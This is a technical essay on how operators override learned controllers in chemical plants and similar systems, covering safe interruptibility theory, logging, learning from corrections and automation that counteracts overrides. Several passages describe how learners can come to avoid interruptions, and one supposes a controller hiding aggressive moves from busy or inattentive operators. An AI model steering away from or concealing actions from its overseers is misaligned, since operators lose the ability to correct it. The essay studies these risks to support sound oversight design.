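The distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi has the longest record of the process-plant cases. It purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's 2026 article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the plant introduced the learned controller. The article was produced with support from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller.

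Engineers first trained the controller on a simulator. Yokogawa (2022) reports that they then checked it against past operating data, including periods with problems, and against live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This let them refuse a bad command before it reached the valves, but it did not test taking over from a controller already moving the valves.

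Direct control began with a test from 17 January to 21 February 2022, in which the controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Over the next year, it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. By 2026, it had been in service for more than four years, and ENEOS's manager attributed no problems to the model. Fixed rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

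In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35-day trial from operators asking whether it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The absence of takeovers may therefore partly reflect reluctance to interrupt a prominent trial, or reassurance from the person who answered the phone. The calls may also have prevented needless overrides. But an operator who feels the need to ask first lacks the immediate authority that an override is meant to provide, even if the switch works perfectly.

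If the AI on this column is switched off, the operator would also have to resume adjusting these two valves by hand every quarter of an hour, perhaps after years without practice. Staff describe the fallback as normal operation through the plant's control system, which had never managed to automate the valves. A simpler automatic controller that could hold the level safely, even if it wasted steam, would make the override easier to use.

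### How often operators step in

A long run without a takeover provides some evidence about the controller but almost none about the override. If takeovers happen at random and at a constant rate, 840 hours without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 280 hours, or about 12 days. Nobody took over or handed back control during those 840 hours, so they set no limit on how often doing so would fail.

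Published intervention counts are scarce. The accounts of Google's data centres and the Trane trials describe how people can intervene but not how often they did, and those of the ENEOS column do not give the share of recommendations that operators rejected. Johannsmeier and Narang publish counts for their robot arm. Across four assembly tasks, their full system needed 62% to 86% fewer interventions than an earlier one. These figures come from training with one skilled operator, and three of the four tasks had a single run, so they do not show how often people would intervene in routine operation.

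Intervention counts are hard to interpret because they depend partly on how people intervene, as well as on how often the policy needs help. Johannsmeier and Narang kept a robot arm's low-level controller the same and changed only how people guided the arm. Interventions fell by 34% to 64% when people pushed the arm directly instead of using a hand-held device. In a plant, a low count could mean that the controller is good, that the override is awkward to use, or that operators are reluctant to use it.

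Planned tests would provide better evidence. Thirty successful tests in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the override fails less than about 10% of the time under the conditions tested, and about 300 would lower that limit to 1%. An engineer can run many of these on a simulator and fewer on the plant. The tests should include states near the edge of the training range, long holds and a recalibrated sensor. For each test, the engineer should record whether the operator's command took effect at once, how far the valve moved on return, and how long the process took to settle.

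## What a controller learns from being overridden

If engineers freeze a learned controller's weights after training, the controller learns nothing from being overridden. Even after a hundred overrides, it will propose the same valve position when it receives the same inputs. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a controller's actions, which new measurements can change while it runs, from its parameters, which change only through training on recorded data.

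If engineers retrain the controller on plant data, every override becomes part of its training. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller daily on about 300 new records a day, one every five minutes, so an hour's override would supply 12. Gao and colleagues note that new weights need validation before release, and that releasing them does not by itself put them in control of a robot. A plant should also keep validation, release and activation separate. If a program installs new weights while an operator is controlling the valve by hand, the operator will hand the loop back to a controller that nobody has seen run.

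### Proposed and applied actions

If the controller proposes opening the column's steam valve to 62% and the operator holds it at 40%, the log needs to record both numbers and who chose the one applied. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) record who chose the applied action at every step of a robot's training.

If the log records only the valve opening the controller proposed, and not the operator's override, a model trained on it will underestimate the valve's effect. Suppose a 62% opening warms the column by 6 °C over the next 20 minutes and a 40% opening does not warm it. If operators override half of the 62% proposals to 40%, the log shows an average warming of 3 °C for 62%. A straight line fitted to these records predicts a 6 °C rise at 84%, so a controller that uses it to get that rise will send far too much steam.

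If the log keeps only the applied action, the process model is still correct, because 40% did leave the column cold. But engineers cannot tell what the policy would have done, and some training methods no longer work properly. On-policy methods improve a policy from its own choices, while off-policy methods can also learn from choices made by others. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) covers automatic filters that correct unsafe actions. In its approach, on-policy methods store the proposed action, while off-policy methods can store the corrected one as if an expert had chosen it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise recommends limiting training on the corrected action alone to off-policy methods.

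Storing the proposal works with a filter that stays in place and always corrects the same action in the same way, because the policy learns what its proposals lead to after filtering. An operator, by contrast, may correct a proposal of 62% on Monday and leave it alone on Tuesday.

Even a complete log can produce a misleading model if the actions in it hardly vary. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on records from the building's fixed rules often predicted from the plant's state alone, without using the actions, and still had low prediction errors. Overrides could cause the same problem. If operators set the valve to 40% whenever steam is short, the model cannot separate the effect of the valve from that of the shortage. Luo and colleagues tested for this by changing one action in the model's input and checking that the prediction moved as engineers expected. For a log of overrides,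 it would also help to record the operator's reason.

### How interruptions change what a controller prefers

Suppose the column can run in two ways. Option A stays close to the purity limit and earns 10 an hour, but operators step in half the time, and then it earns 2. Option B keeps a wider margin, earns 7, and nobody interferes. A learner that averages over the interruptions values option A at

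0.5·10 + 0.5·2 = 6

and picks B. A learner that values A as if nobody would interrupt puts it at 10 and picks A. The averaging learner changes its choice once operators step in more than 37.5% of the time.

The averaging learner is right that A earns 6 and B earns 7 while operators behave this way. But the operators' habits have become part of the task. If they grow used to option A and stop interfering, a controller that has settled on B will keep earning 3 an hour less than it could with A. Training also rewards any way of running at 10 that operators don't notice.

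Ordinary training can include this averaging unintentionally. Luo and colleagues scored each action by the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, whatever happened in that time. If someone takes over after five minutes, power use in the remaining ten still counts towards the score for the controller's action unless engineers remove the record.

### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so training favours staying indoors.

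Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the robot's surroundings. While interrupted, the robot follows a substitute policy, π_INT, and otherwise its own policy, π:

INT(π) = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here I is 1 when an interruption is called for and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the robot complies. A policy is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not spoil what it eventually learns. More exactly, θ must rise towards 1, and the policy must approach the performance of the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

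Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, meets this definition if it keeps exploring, and that standard Sarsa, an on-policy method, does not. Both estimate Q(s, a), the future reward expected from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action actually taken

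The reward is r, the next state is s′, and γ discounts later rewards. In the column example, suppose γ is 1 and choosing A leads to a state where continuing earns 10 and cutting back earns 2. Q-learning uses the better of the two and values A at 10. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, and because the operator cut back half the time, it values A at 6. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by drawing the next action, a′, from the robot's own policy, even when a person has imposed a different one.

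Q-learning's advantage depends on which action the log records. If a program records the operator's cut as "continue" because the controller proposed continuing, the estimate for continuing falls to 6, and Q-learning also picks B.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explained that the two methods differ because what an off-policy method learns does not depend on how its actions are chosen. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not predict the result, since the repaired Sarsa is still on-policy. They also found that methods which score a whole policy by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, can learn to avoid interruptions, either by steering towards states where overrides are rarer or by choosing actions that do not trigger one.

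Langlois and Everitt point out that a learner that ignores interruptions will also fail to detect and avoid damage to itself. This suggests that a plant's log should distinguish a valve that sticks at 60% from an operator who holds it there, because the controller should adapt to the sticking valve but not to the operator.

### Assumptions a plant would violate

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, but no sequence of valve moves can return a wrecked column to normal running. The learner must also try every action in every state repeatedly, including actions that no plant would permit. The state must contain everything that affects what happens next, whereas a real column has delays, unmeasured feed changes and equipment that slowly fouls. Even where the assumptions hold, the result describes what happens after unlimited training and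 doesn't show which actions the controller will rate highest after three months.

The exploration condition conflicts with operator override. If people interrupt every time the column enters some state, the controller never gets to try anything else there. Orseau and Armstrong solve this by letting the controller disregard some interruptions. In one of their schedules, it does so with probability c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, the controller would disregard one command in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. An operator's command has to take effect every time, so this exploration would have to happen in a simulator.

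The guarantee also covers only one learner. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it can fail when several learn together.

### When a controller should avoid overrides

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the learner has nothing to learn about the task from an interruption. In a plant, however, an override often indicates a fault. Suppose that in the half of cases where operators cut option A back, the column was about to flood, and continuing would have lowered the reward by 50. Whether Q-learning can account for this depends on whether the controller's measurements show the flooding.

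| Why operators cut A back | True value of A if the controller acts alone | Q-learning's value for A | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness, with no fault | 10 | 10 | A, correctly |
| Flooding that the controller can measure | 6 | 6 | B, correctly |
| Flooding that the controller cannot measure | −20 | 10 | A, dangerously |

In the second case, the controller can learn to cut back by itself when flooding begins, if it has learned the penalty for flooding in a simulator. It then earns 10 half the time and 2 the other half, so it is right to prefer B. In the third case, the controller cannot tell a healthy column from a flooding one. Its experience of "continue" comes only from times when operators allowed it, and those always earned 10. Without the operators, it would earn 10 half the time and lose 50 the other half.

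The averaging learner values A at 6 in all three cases and always picks B, which is the safe choice when operators know something the sensors do not report. Deleting the interrupted records would be worse, because only the good runs of A would remain. Orseau and Armstrong warn that such deletions are likely to introduce a bias.

Avoiding corrections is desirable when they come from a fixed safety filter, because the filter applies its rule at every step and a controller can avoid correction only by staying within the limits it enforces. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, the opposite of Orseau and Armstrong's approach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with the same filter they will have when deployed, and the robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

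Operators' attention varies, so a controller can reduce overrides without running the plant any better. It might save aggressive moves for a busy shift, or make them in steps too small to notice. No one has reported this from a plant. Engineers can look for it by comparing the controller's actions under similar process conditions on different shifts, or in a simulator with overrides switched on and off.

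Penalising the fault is safer than penalising the override. If operators step in because the column is close to flooding, engineers should add a measurement that detects flooding and penalise flooding in the reward. The controller then gains nothing by flooding the column unobserved. Planned takeovers are different because a controller should prepare for maintenance at a known time. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to train a controller to do this.

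### Learning from a person's corrections

An override also shows what a person did instead, and robotics researchers have begun to train policies on these corrections. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to insert industrial connectors with clearances of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. A person could hold down a button to replace the policy's actions with their own. After three hours of training, the arm succeeded in all its test insertions, compared with 45% when it trained without these corrections. It took 3.5 seconds per insertion, while a human expert took 4.5. People tended to align the connector one axis at a time, but the policy learned to align several at once. A version that only imitated people succeeded in 80% of insertions and took 7.4 seconds.

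Corrections can be useful even when they are not the best way to do the task. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of corrections from eight people with experience of operating robots remotely, who each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. It compared each correction with the robot's own action, using value estimates from a separate policy trained to a high standard. By these estimates, the human action was better in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. About 30% of the periods of human control moved the task further from completion.

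This measure is probably somewhat unfair to the participants. It estimates how well the trained policy would do after the person's action, so someone who was setting up a different grasp could score badly for the first move of a sound plan. Participants also steered the arm with a hand-held device that allowed only some of the arm's movements. Even so, the result gives little support for treating every correction as the right answer.

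Participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and seldom in response to a single bad action, so the last action before an override may not be the mistake. The existing method RLIF penalises whatever the robot did just before a person took over. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed.

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead add a small reward to the steps when a person is in control, which encourages the robot to explore what the person did. They keep this bonus out of the value estimates for earlier steps. Otherwise the robot would learn to value the failures that brought a person in, and would seek interruptions instead of avoiding them. On three tasks with a real robot arm, with one person supervising all the training, success rates were 10 to 50% higher than with other methods, and people did almost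 30% less correcting.

Zhao and colleagues train a policy that stays close to people's actions where they make similar moves in similar states, and relies more on its own estimate of reward where they vary. In one of the eight real tasks they tested, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, pure imitation fell to 40% success as flawed corrections accumulated, while their method held 100% after an hour.

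However, operators can consistently take the wrong action. The Texas City crews routinely let the level rise too high during start-ups, and a controller that treated consistent actions as correct could have learned to overfill the tower.

### Obedience without imitation

An operator's command that a controller should obey is not necessarily a good training example. If an operator shuts the steam valve because a crew is working beside the column, the controller protects the crew by obeying. But a controller trained to imitate the operator learns to shut the valve whenever the temperature, flow and pressure are similar, even when no one is working there.

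A controller may do better to accept overrides without learning to imitate them. In the earlier example, accepting every override could be the better rule even though only 45% of them were right. A policy that copied those overrides would also copy the wrong ones and repeat them when no operator was there to notice.

Engineers can use every override to improve a model of the process, because each one shows how the plant responded to an action, whether or not the action was wise. They should be more selective about training the policy to repeat the operator's action. An override for maintenance should not count as an example of good control, and one for a suspected fault should count only after someone has checked what happened.

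### From robot arms to slow processes

Robot trials produce far more corrections than a plant would. Stranghöner and colleagues' robot arm had at most nine seconds for each attempt before a program returned it to the start, so three hours would allow more than a thousand attempts, ignoring reset time. A distillation column does not reset, and operators of the ENEOS column used to adjust it about every 15 minutes, or 12 times in three hours. The learned controller there then ran for 840 hours without a takeover, which would have supplied no corrections.

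Teegavarapu and colleagues collected about 40,000 steps of human control. At one record every five minutes, an operator would need to hold a loop in manual for about 139 days to produce that many records, and most of them would show the same valve position.

It is also harder in a plant to tell whether a correction worked. It is clear within seconds whether a connector is in place, but a change in steam may take hours to affect product purity, and the feed may change in the meantime. People in the robot trials watched one machine and stepped in to help it finish the task, whereas a plant operator has hundreds of loops and may take one over for reasons unrelated to how well it was running.

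The need to record who chose each action and the warning against pure imitation both apply to plants, but the reported gains in success rate and training time do not. Because a plant has so few overrides to learn from, engineers could get more out of each by replaying it in a simulator. They would start from the state of the column at the takeover, run the simulation once with the operator's valve position and once with the controller's, and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if the simulator includes whatever made the operator step in.

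## When other automated loops work against an override

An operator can hold a valve where they want it and still fail to change the process, because other automatic loops move their own valves to compensate. Operators sometimes want this compensation, but it can also defeat the override. Engineers have no agreed rule for what the other loops should do. Formal work on takeovers can also exclude the problem by assumption. *Flip-Team* (2026) models takeover as a game between a person and an autonomous agent in which only one of them controls the system at any time. In a plant, the operator may control one valve while the automation controls all the others.

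### Two valves and one header

Suppose two lines feed steam into a header, a large pipe that supplies several units. The header pressure, in bar, is

y = u1 + 0.5·u2

Here u1 and u2 are the valve openings on lines 1 and 2, on a scale from 0 to 20. A pressure controller holds the header at 10 bar with u1 at 8 and u2 at 4.

The operator puts valve 1 in manual and cuts it to 4. With valve 2 still at 4, the pressure would fall to 6 bar. The controller therefore opens valve 2 to 12, and the pressure returns to 4 + 0.5·12 = 10 bar. As long as valve 2 has travel left, the controller's integral action offsets any change the operator makes to valve 1.

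If the operator wanted to rest the boiler on line 1, this is what they needed. If they wanted a lower pressure, perhaps because a weld on the header looked doubtful, the automation has undone the override and also tripled the opening of valve 2. The command is the same in both cases, so no controller can work out the aim from it alone. The fourth condition for an override, that the automation does not undo its effect by other means, only makes sense once someone has specified which effect the operator wanted.

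An operator who wants 6 bar would do better to lower the pressure setpoint. But someone in a hurry may adjust the nearest valve instead, and a supervisory controller may be writing the setpoint.

### The crash at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, this kind of compensation contributed to the crash of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, at Nagoya, Japan. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the copilot was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. He then engaged the autopilot, which began the climb while he pushed the control column forward to descend.

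The elevator responded to the copilot's nose-down inputs, but the autopilot's trim function moved the horizontal stabiliser the other way, from −5.3 degrees to its nose-up limit of about −12.3. The stabiliser has about three times the elevator's surface area, so it eventually overpowered the elevator. The copilot also tried the electric trim switches, but they did not work while the autopilot was on. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

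In most modes, a push of more than 15 kg on the column would have disconnected the autopilot. In land and go-around modes, the pilot could override the elevator, but no amount of force would stop the automatic trim. The flight manual warned of this. In June 1993, Airbus had recommended, but not required, a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode above 400 feet, and the airline had put it off. The designers had assumed that pilots would not push against an engaged autopilot for long.

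In its *Safety Recommendations* (2022), Japan's Aircraft Accident Commission called for an override that gives the crew safe control at any altitude or phase of flight once they push hard enough on the controls. It also called for protection against a prolonged override driving the stabiliser out of position, and a warning when the stabiliser keeps moving. A plant could apply the same ideas by stopping the other loops, limiting how far they can go, or at least showing the operator what they are doing.

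### Letting the other loops carry on

The narrowest rule suspends only the loops directly above the one the operator has taken over. Ordinary cascades do this through initialization. On the header, this rule still lets the pressure controller use valve 2, so the pressure returns to 10 bar.

This rule keeps most of the plant under control and doesn't require guessing what the operator is trying to do. Power and heating plants rely on it. Siemens' *Boiler Control Overview* (2012) describes several boilers feeding one header, where an operator can put one boiler in manual at a constant firing rate while the others follow the demand for steam. The other boilers are meant to compensate, so that the operator can fix one boiler's output without disturbing the units that use the steam. The rule fails when an operator cuts back a boiler to lower the header pressure, because the other boilers compensate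 for that too.

A more capable version lets the remaining controls re-optimise around the override, as an MPC does when it loses an output. In their survey of commercial MPC products, Qin and Badgwell (2003) say that one general aim of MPC is to control as much of the plant as possible after a failure. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) proposes something similar for teams of people and AI agents. A person can decline a task, and the program then sets that person's capacity for it to zero and recalculates the plan.

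Re-optimising makes the best use of the remaining equipment and can respect limits and priorities that a single loop would ignore. But if the operator overrode valve 1 to lower the pressure, an MPC that models that valve's effect can counteract the override sooner than an ordinary controller. It can open valve 2 before the pressure has fallen, whereas an ordinary controller waits for an error.

Losing one output can also leave the MPC with a badly posed problem. Qin and Badgwell give the example of temperatures on neighbouring trays of a distillation column, which respond so similarly that controlling them separately takes very large moves. MPC products test for this at every run because engineers can hardly check every combination of available outputs beforehand. The largest application in the survey had 283 adjustable quantities, so operators could take over any of 39,903 different pairs.

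### The same choice in a three-level cascade

In a cascade, the compensation may come from a part of the process the operator is not watching. Suppose a learned supervisor sets the column's temperature setpoint and reflux flow target. The temperature controller sets the steam flow, and the flow controller moves the valve. As in the earlier MPC example, each t/h of steam raises the lower temperature by 2 °C and the upper by 1 °C, and each t/h of reflux reduces them by 1 °C and 2 °C, respectively.

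The operator takes over the flow loop and cuts the steam by 3 t/h. If nothing else changed, the lower temperature would fall by 6 °C and the upper by 3 °C. The temperature controller goes idle, so the supervisor's temperature setpoint no longer has any effect, but its reflux setpoint still does. A supervisor that minimises the sum of the squared errors would cut reflux by 2.4 t/h. The lower temperature then falls by only 3.6 °C, and the upper one rises by 1.8 °C. That suits an operator who wanted to save steam, but not one who wanted to cool the column, because the top is now hotter.

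The table compares the candidate rules on both examples.

| Rule | Header | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend only the loops directly above | Valve 2 opens to 12, pressure returns to 10 bar | Supervisor keeps moving reflux, with a result that depends on its training |
| Let the rest re-optimise | The same, but possibly sooner | Reflux cut by 2.4 t/h, temperatures change by −3.6 and +1.8 °C |
| Freeze every loop that shares the variable | Valve 2 stays at 4, pressure falls to 6 bar | Reflux stays put, temperatures fall by 6 and 3 °C |
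| Operator states the aim: spare line 1, or save steam | Valve 2 opens to 12, pressure returns to 10 bar | Reflux cut by 2.4 t/h, as with re-optimising |
| Operator states the aim: lower the pressure, or cool the column | Valve 2 stays at 4, then holds the pressure at 6 bar | Reflux holds one temperature at its new, lower target |

### Freezing everything that shares the variable

Freezing the other loops lets the operator's command take full effect. Someone who cuts steam in an emergency sees the pressure fall and doesn't have to find out which other controller is restoring it. Aviation often follows this rule, since disconnecting the autopilot also stops its automatic trim. After the Nagoya crash, the US NTSB recommended that the A300's autopilot disconnect whenever the pilot applied a specified input, at any altitude and in any mode.

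A plant operator cannot run hundreds of loops by hand the way two pilots can fly an aircraft. *OrchVis* (2025) cites research showing that the effort of directing agents one by one grows at least in proportion to their number, and argues that people should steer at the level of goals. If taking over one valve stops twenty other loops, the operator has to run those by hand too, probably at a bad moment.

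Freezing also removes regulation that the process still needs. If demand for steam rises after the override and pulls the header pressure from 6 to 5 bar, the pressure stays there because valve 2 is frozen at 4. If the operator had instead set a new target of 6 bar, the controller would open valve 2 to 6 and hold the pressure. On a reactor that produces its own heat, a frozen cooling loop could be far more dangerous than an unwanted correction.

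Engineers would also have to decide how far the freeze extends. Steam pressure affects every column on the header, and each column affects the units downstream, so a freeze applied literally could stop most of a plant.

Qin and Badgwell report that two MPC products shut down completely and immediately if the measurement of a critical controlled quantity fails. If a less important measurement fails, the products continue with the value the model predicts. Shutting down makes sense when the controller loses a measurement it needs, but an override on valve 1 leaves the pressure measurement intact.

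### Asking the operator

The operator could state the aim, since the command does not show it. MPC products already offer a crude way to do this. According to Qin and Badgwell, an MPC normally controls a quantity only if its measurement is good and the operator has enabled control of it. To lower the header pressure, the operator can take over valve 1 and disable pressure control. This requires two actions, and an operator who forgets the second gets the opposite of what they wanted. Entering a new pressure target is better than disabling control, because the pressure stays regulated.

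*Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more explicit scheme for language models that plan the work of several robots. The operator sends each instruction as a constraint, a priority or a strategy, and specifies which robots or tasks it applies to and how long it lasts. A program rejects incomplete instructions before they reach the planner, and the planner cannot alter the accepted ones.

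Tran and colleagues tested nine models, including older ones such as GPT-4o, in simulated scenarios. When a task appeared partway through and the operator's instruction gave it priority, six models completed more of the work than they did without the instruction. Two did worse, and one of these fell from 80% to zero. When the instruction limited how many robots could use a narrow corridor, two models improved and four got worse. These results show that a model may respond poorly even to a clear statement of what the operator wants. The experiment did not test whether structured instructions work better than plain text, because the comparison runs included no instruction.

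Asking operators for a reason also takes time and can make overriding harder. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that if an operator often overrides wrongly, the system might ask for extra confirmation. If the valve waited for the answer, the override would no longer take effect unconditionally. The valve should therefore move before the system asks.

The plant then needs a default for the time before the operator answers. Engineers could choose one for each shared quantity by comparing the harm from wrongly counteracting the override with the harm from wrongly allowing it. If a dozen units depend on the header, the other loops should probably keep holding its pressure. If an operator cuts the heat to a reactor that might overheat, the other loops should not restore it. Such defaults will sometimes be wrong, but operators can learn them in advance.

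Whatever the default, the screen should show the compensation as it happens. Writing in Control, McMillan recalls a batch reactor where any of 12 constraint controllers could set the feed rate, and operators could always see which one was setting it. For the header, the screen could show that valve 2 has opened from 4 to 9 since the takeover and that the pressure target is still 10 bar. An operator who wanted a lower pressure would then know to change the target.

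### Why a learned controller with many outputs is harder

An engineer can predict what a proportional-integral loop will do after an override, because it acts to return its own measurement to the setpoint. No such rule predicts the response of a learned controller with a dozen outputs. Its network computes all the outputs together, and when the operator takes over one of them, it still computes the rest as if its own value for that output would be applied. In the earlier MPC example, carrying out the remaining half of a joint plan was worse than doing nothing. An MPC can solve its problem again with the overridden output fixed, but a trained network can respond only in the ways it learned in training.

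The network may also respond to the override as a disturbance. If its training included sticking valves, it probably received more reward for compensating for them, and a valve that an operator is holding at 4 looks the same in the measurements as one that has stuck there. If its training included nothing similar, the network is extrapolating, and engineers have little basis for predicting what it will do.

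Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability or remove lasting errors. After the override on the header, a learned controller might stop with valve 2 at 10 and the pressure at 9 bar. That meets neither aim, and the operator cannot tell whether the controller has finished. Tests with both valves available would not show that the process stays stable when the controller can use only one.

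Placing a model predictive controller (MPC) below the learned controller helps only partly. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which a learned scheduler sets targets and an MPC below it enforces the limits. The MPC would keep the compensation for an override within those limits, but it would also do some of the compensating.

Engineers could give the network an extra input for each output, showing whether an operator is holding that output, and hold outputs at random during training. They would then have to test the result. For a controller with 20 outputs, it is manageable to simulate the 20 cases in which one output is held and the 190 in which two are, but there are more than a million combinations in all.

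When an operator takes over one output, a simpler default is to suspend the learned supervisor on all related outputs and leave the conventional loops running. On the column, the reflux loop would then hold its last setpoint, and the temperatures would fall by 6 and 3 °C, as the operator would expect. The plant would lose some optimisation but keep basic regulation. On the header, the conventional pressure loop would still open valve 2, so this default makes the compensation more predictable but does not always prevent it.

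### Interrupting one of several learners

When several controllers keep learning, an override on one can also change what the others learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not brake when Bob's car is too close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, accepting a small penalty to go faster, and Adam no longer dares to use his brakes even though they still work. Making each car safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense would not prevent this.

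El Mhamdi and colleagues define a group of learners as dynamically safely interruptible if it meets two conditions:

1. Interruptions do not prevent exploration. The learners still try every combination of actions in every state without end, even as the probability that they obey an interruption rises towards 1.
2. Interruptions do not distort the updates. Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate does not depend on how likely interruptions are.

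Unlike Orseau and Armstrong, they do not require the learners to reach the best policy. Learners that adapt to one another often have no guarantee of reaching it, even without interruptions.

The result depends on whether the learners observe one another's actions. In a game like the one in the proof, two learners, A and B, each choose "low" or "high", and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Suppose B chooses "low" 90% of the time when left alone, and an operator then forces it to choose "high" in half of all rounds. The table shows the average reward A would learn to expect from each choice.

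| What A records | Value of "low", no interruptions | Value of "low", B interrupted half the time | Value of "high", B interrupted half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own action | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Both actions, when B chose "low" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both actions, when B chose "high" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A records only its own action, overriding B makes "high" look better, and A changes its preference even though nobody interrupted it. If A records both actions, its estimates stay the same however often the operator steps in. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that learners that see all the actions meet the definition if they explore enough and use a suitable update rule, such as Q-learning. Independent Q-learners, which see only their own actions, do not meet it.

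With ten settings per valve, a learner that sees the actions of six valves has a million combinations to evaluate in each state, instead of the ten for its own valve. The remedy for independent learners is to signal all of them whenever anyone interrupts any of them, and to discard the records from those steps. In the example, A's value for "low" then returns to 0.9. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores safe interruptibility.

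In a large plant, this could leave very little to learn from. If operators override each controller 5% of the time, independently of the others, 20 controllers have about 36% of their records left, and 100 controllers have 0.6%. The exploration condition is as impractical here as for a single learner. Under one of the permitted schedules, each learner could still disregard about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, or nine and a half years at one step every five minutes. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt every learner at every step, and they expect that real systems could move faster.

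### What the theorems leave out

The theorems concern what controllers learn from an override and don't limit what other controllers do during it. A learner that observes both header valves could meet the definition and still open valve 2 to 12 when the operator cuts valve 1, because it has correctly learned that this setting restores 10 bar.

The model includes physical coupling, since the next state depends on the combined actions of all the learners. But it assumes that every learner observes the complete state. On a real column, the effects of an override last for hours after the operator releases it, and some occur where there is no sensor. The interruption signal has ended by then, so an independent learner may attribute the slow recovery to its own latest action.

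Discarding records is also safe only if the chance of an interruption depends on the state and actions the learner can see, not on what is about to happen. Otherwise, discarding them biases learning, as it does with a single learner. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that removing every record that leads to a particular state would teach a learner that it can never reach that state.

The proofs cover estimates stored in tables but not neural networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a network might fit too closely to the states that interruptions push the system into. They suggest training more often on records from long after the last interruption, which should also reduce the errors from slow recoveries.

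### Handing back several levels

Operators may take over several levels of a cascade at different times and for different reasons. Suppose that at 8:00 an operator puts the steam valve in manual because technicians are working on the flow meter. At 10:00 the feed changes, and the operator replaces the learned supervisor's temperature setpoint of 90 °C with 86 °C. At noon a shift manager switches off the supervisor because an analyser has failed. The technicians finish working on the flow meter at 14:00.

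At that point, only the reason for the first override no longer applies. The operator can return the flow loop to cascade, which reconnects the temperature controller at 86 °C, while the supervisor stays off. A single button that returned everything to automatic would cancel two decisions that still apply. The 86 °C setpoint also needs checking before the loops reconnect, because the operator chose it four hours earlier and it has not yet affected the steam.

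If the analyser is back while the valve is still in manual, the manager should normally wait before switching the supervisor on again. Otherwise the supervisor would control reflux but not steam, and might start compensating for the override. Restoring the loops in the usual order, from the inner loop outwards, avoids this. Switching the supervisor on earlier makes sense if the operator wants the rest of the plant to work around the fixed steam flow and the supervisor can treat that flow as fixed.

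A reminder that lists current overrides should therefore show each of these separately, with its own condition for release. In Tran and colleagues' scheme, a new instruction replaces an earlier one of the same type only if both concern the same robot or task, and the others stay in force. A plant could copy that rule, but it should not copy the automatic expiry of some instructions when a job is complete or after a set number of planning cycles, because a person should release each override.

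Compensation that built up during an override also has to unwind. On the header, valve 1 is at 4 and valve 2 at 12 when the operator hands back control. If valve 1 jumped to its old position of 8, the pressure would rise toward 8 + 0.5·12 = 14 bar. A smooth return starts from 4 and 12 and closes valve 2 by two steps for each step that valve 1 opens, which keeps the pressure at 10 bar, for example at positions 6 and 8. Many pairs of positions give 10 bar, so the pressure setpoint does not determine where to stop, and someone has to specify how the lines share the load. Siemens gives each boiler an adjustable bias for this.

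Releasing frozen loops at the same time causes a similar problem. Suppose each valve has its own pressure controller, and both controllers were frozen with the header at 6 bar. If each one corrects the full 4 bar error, valve 1 opens to 8 and valve 2 to 12, and the pressure again heads for 14 bar. An operator can avoid this by releasing one loop and letting the pressure settle before releasing the other.

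At Nagoya, the stabiliser stayed at −12.3 degrees after the crew disconnected the autopilot, and the captain took over without knowing its position. Before returning a loop to automatic control or taking over from another person, an operator should check every valve that moved in response to the override, as well as the one held manually.
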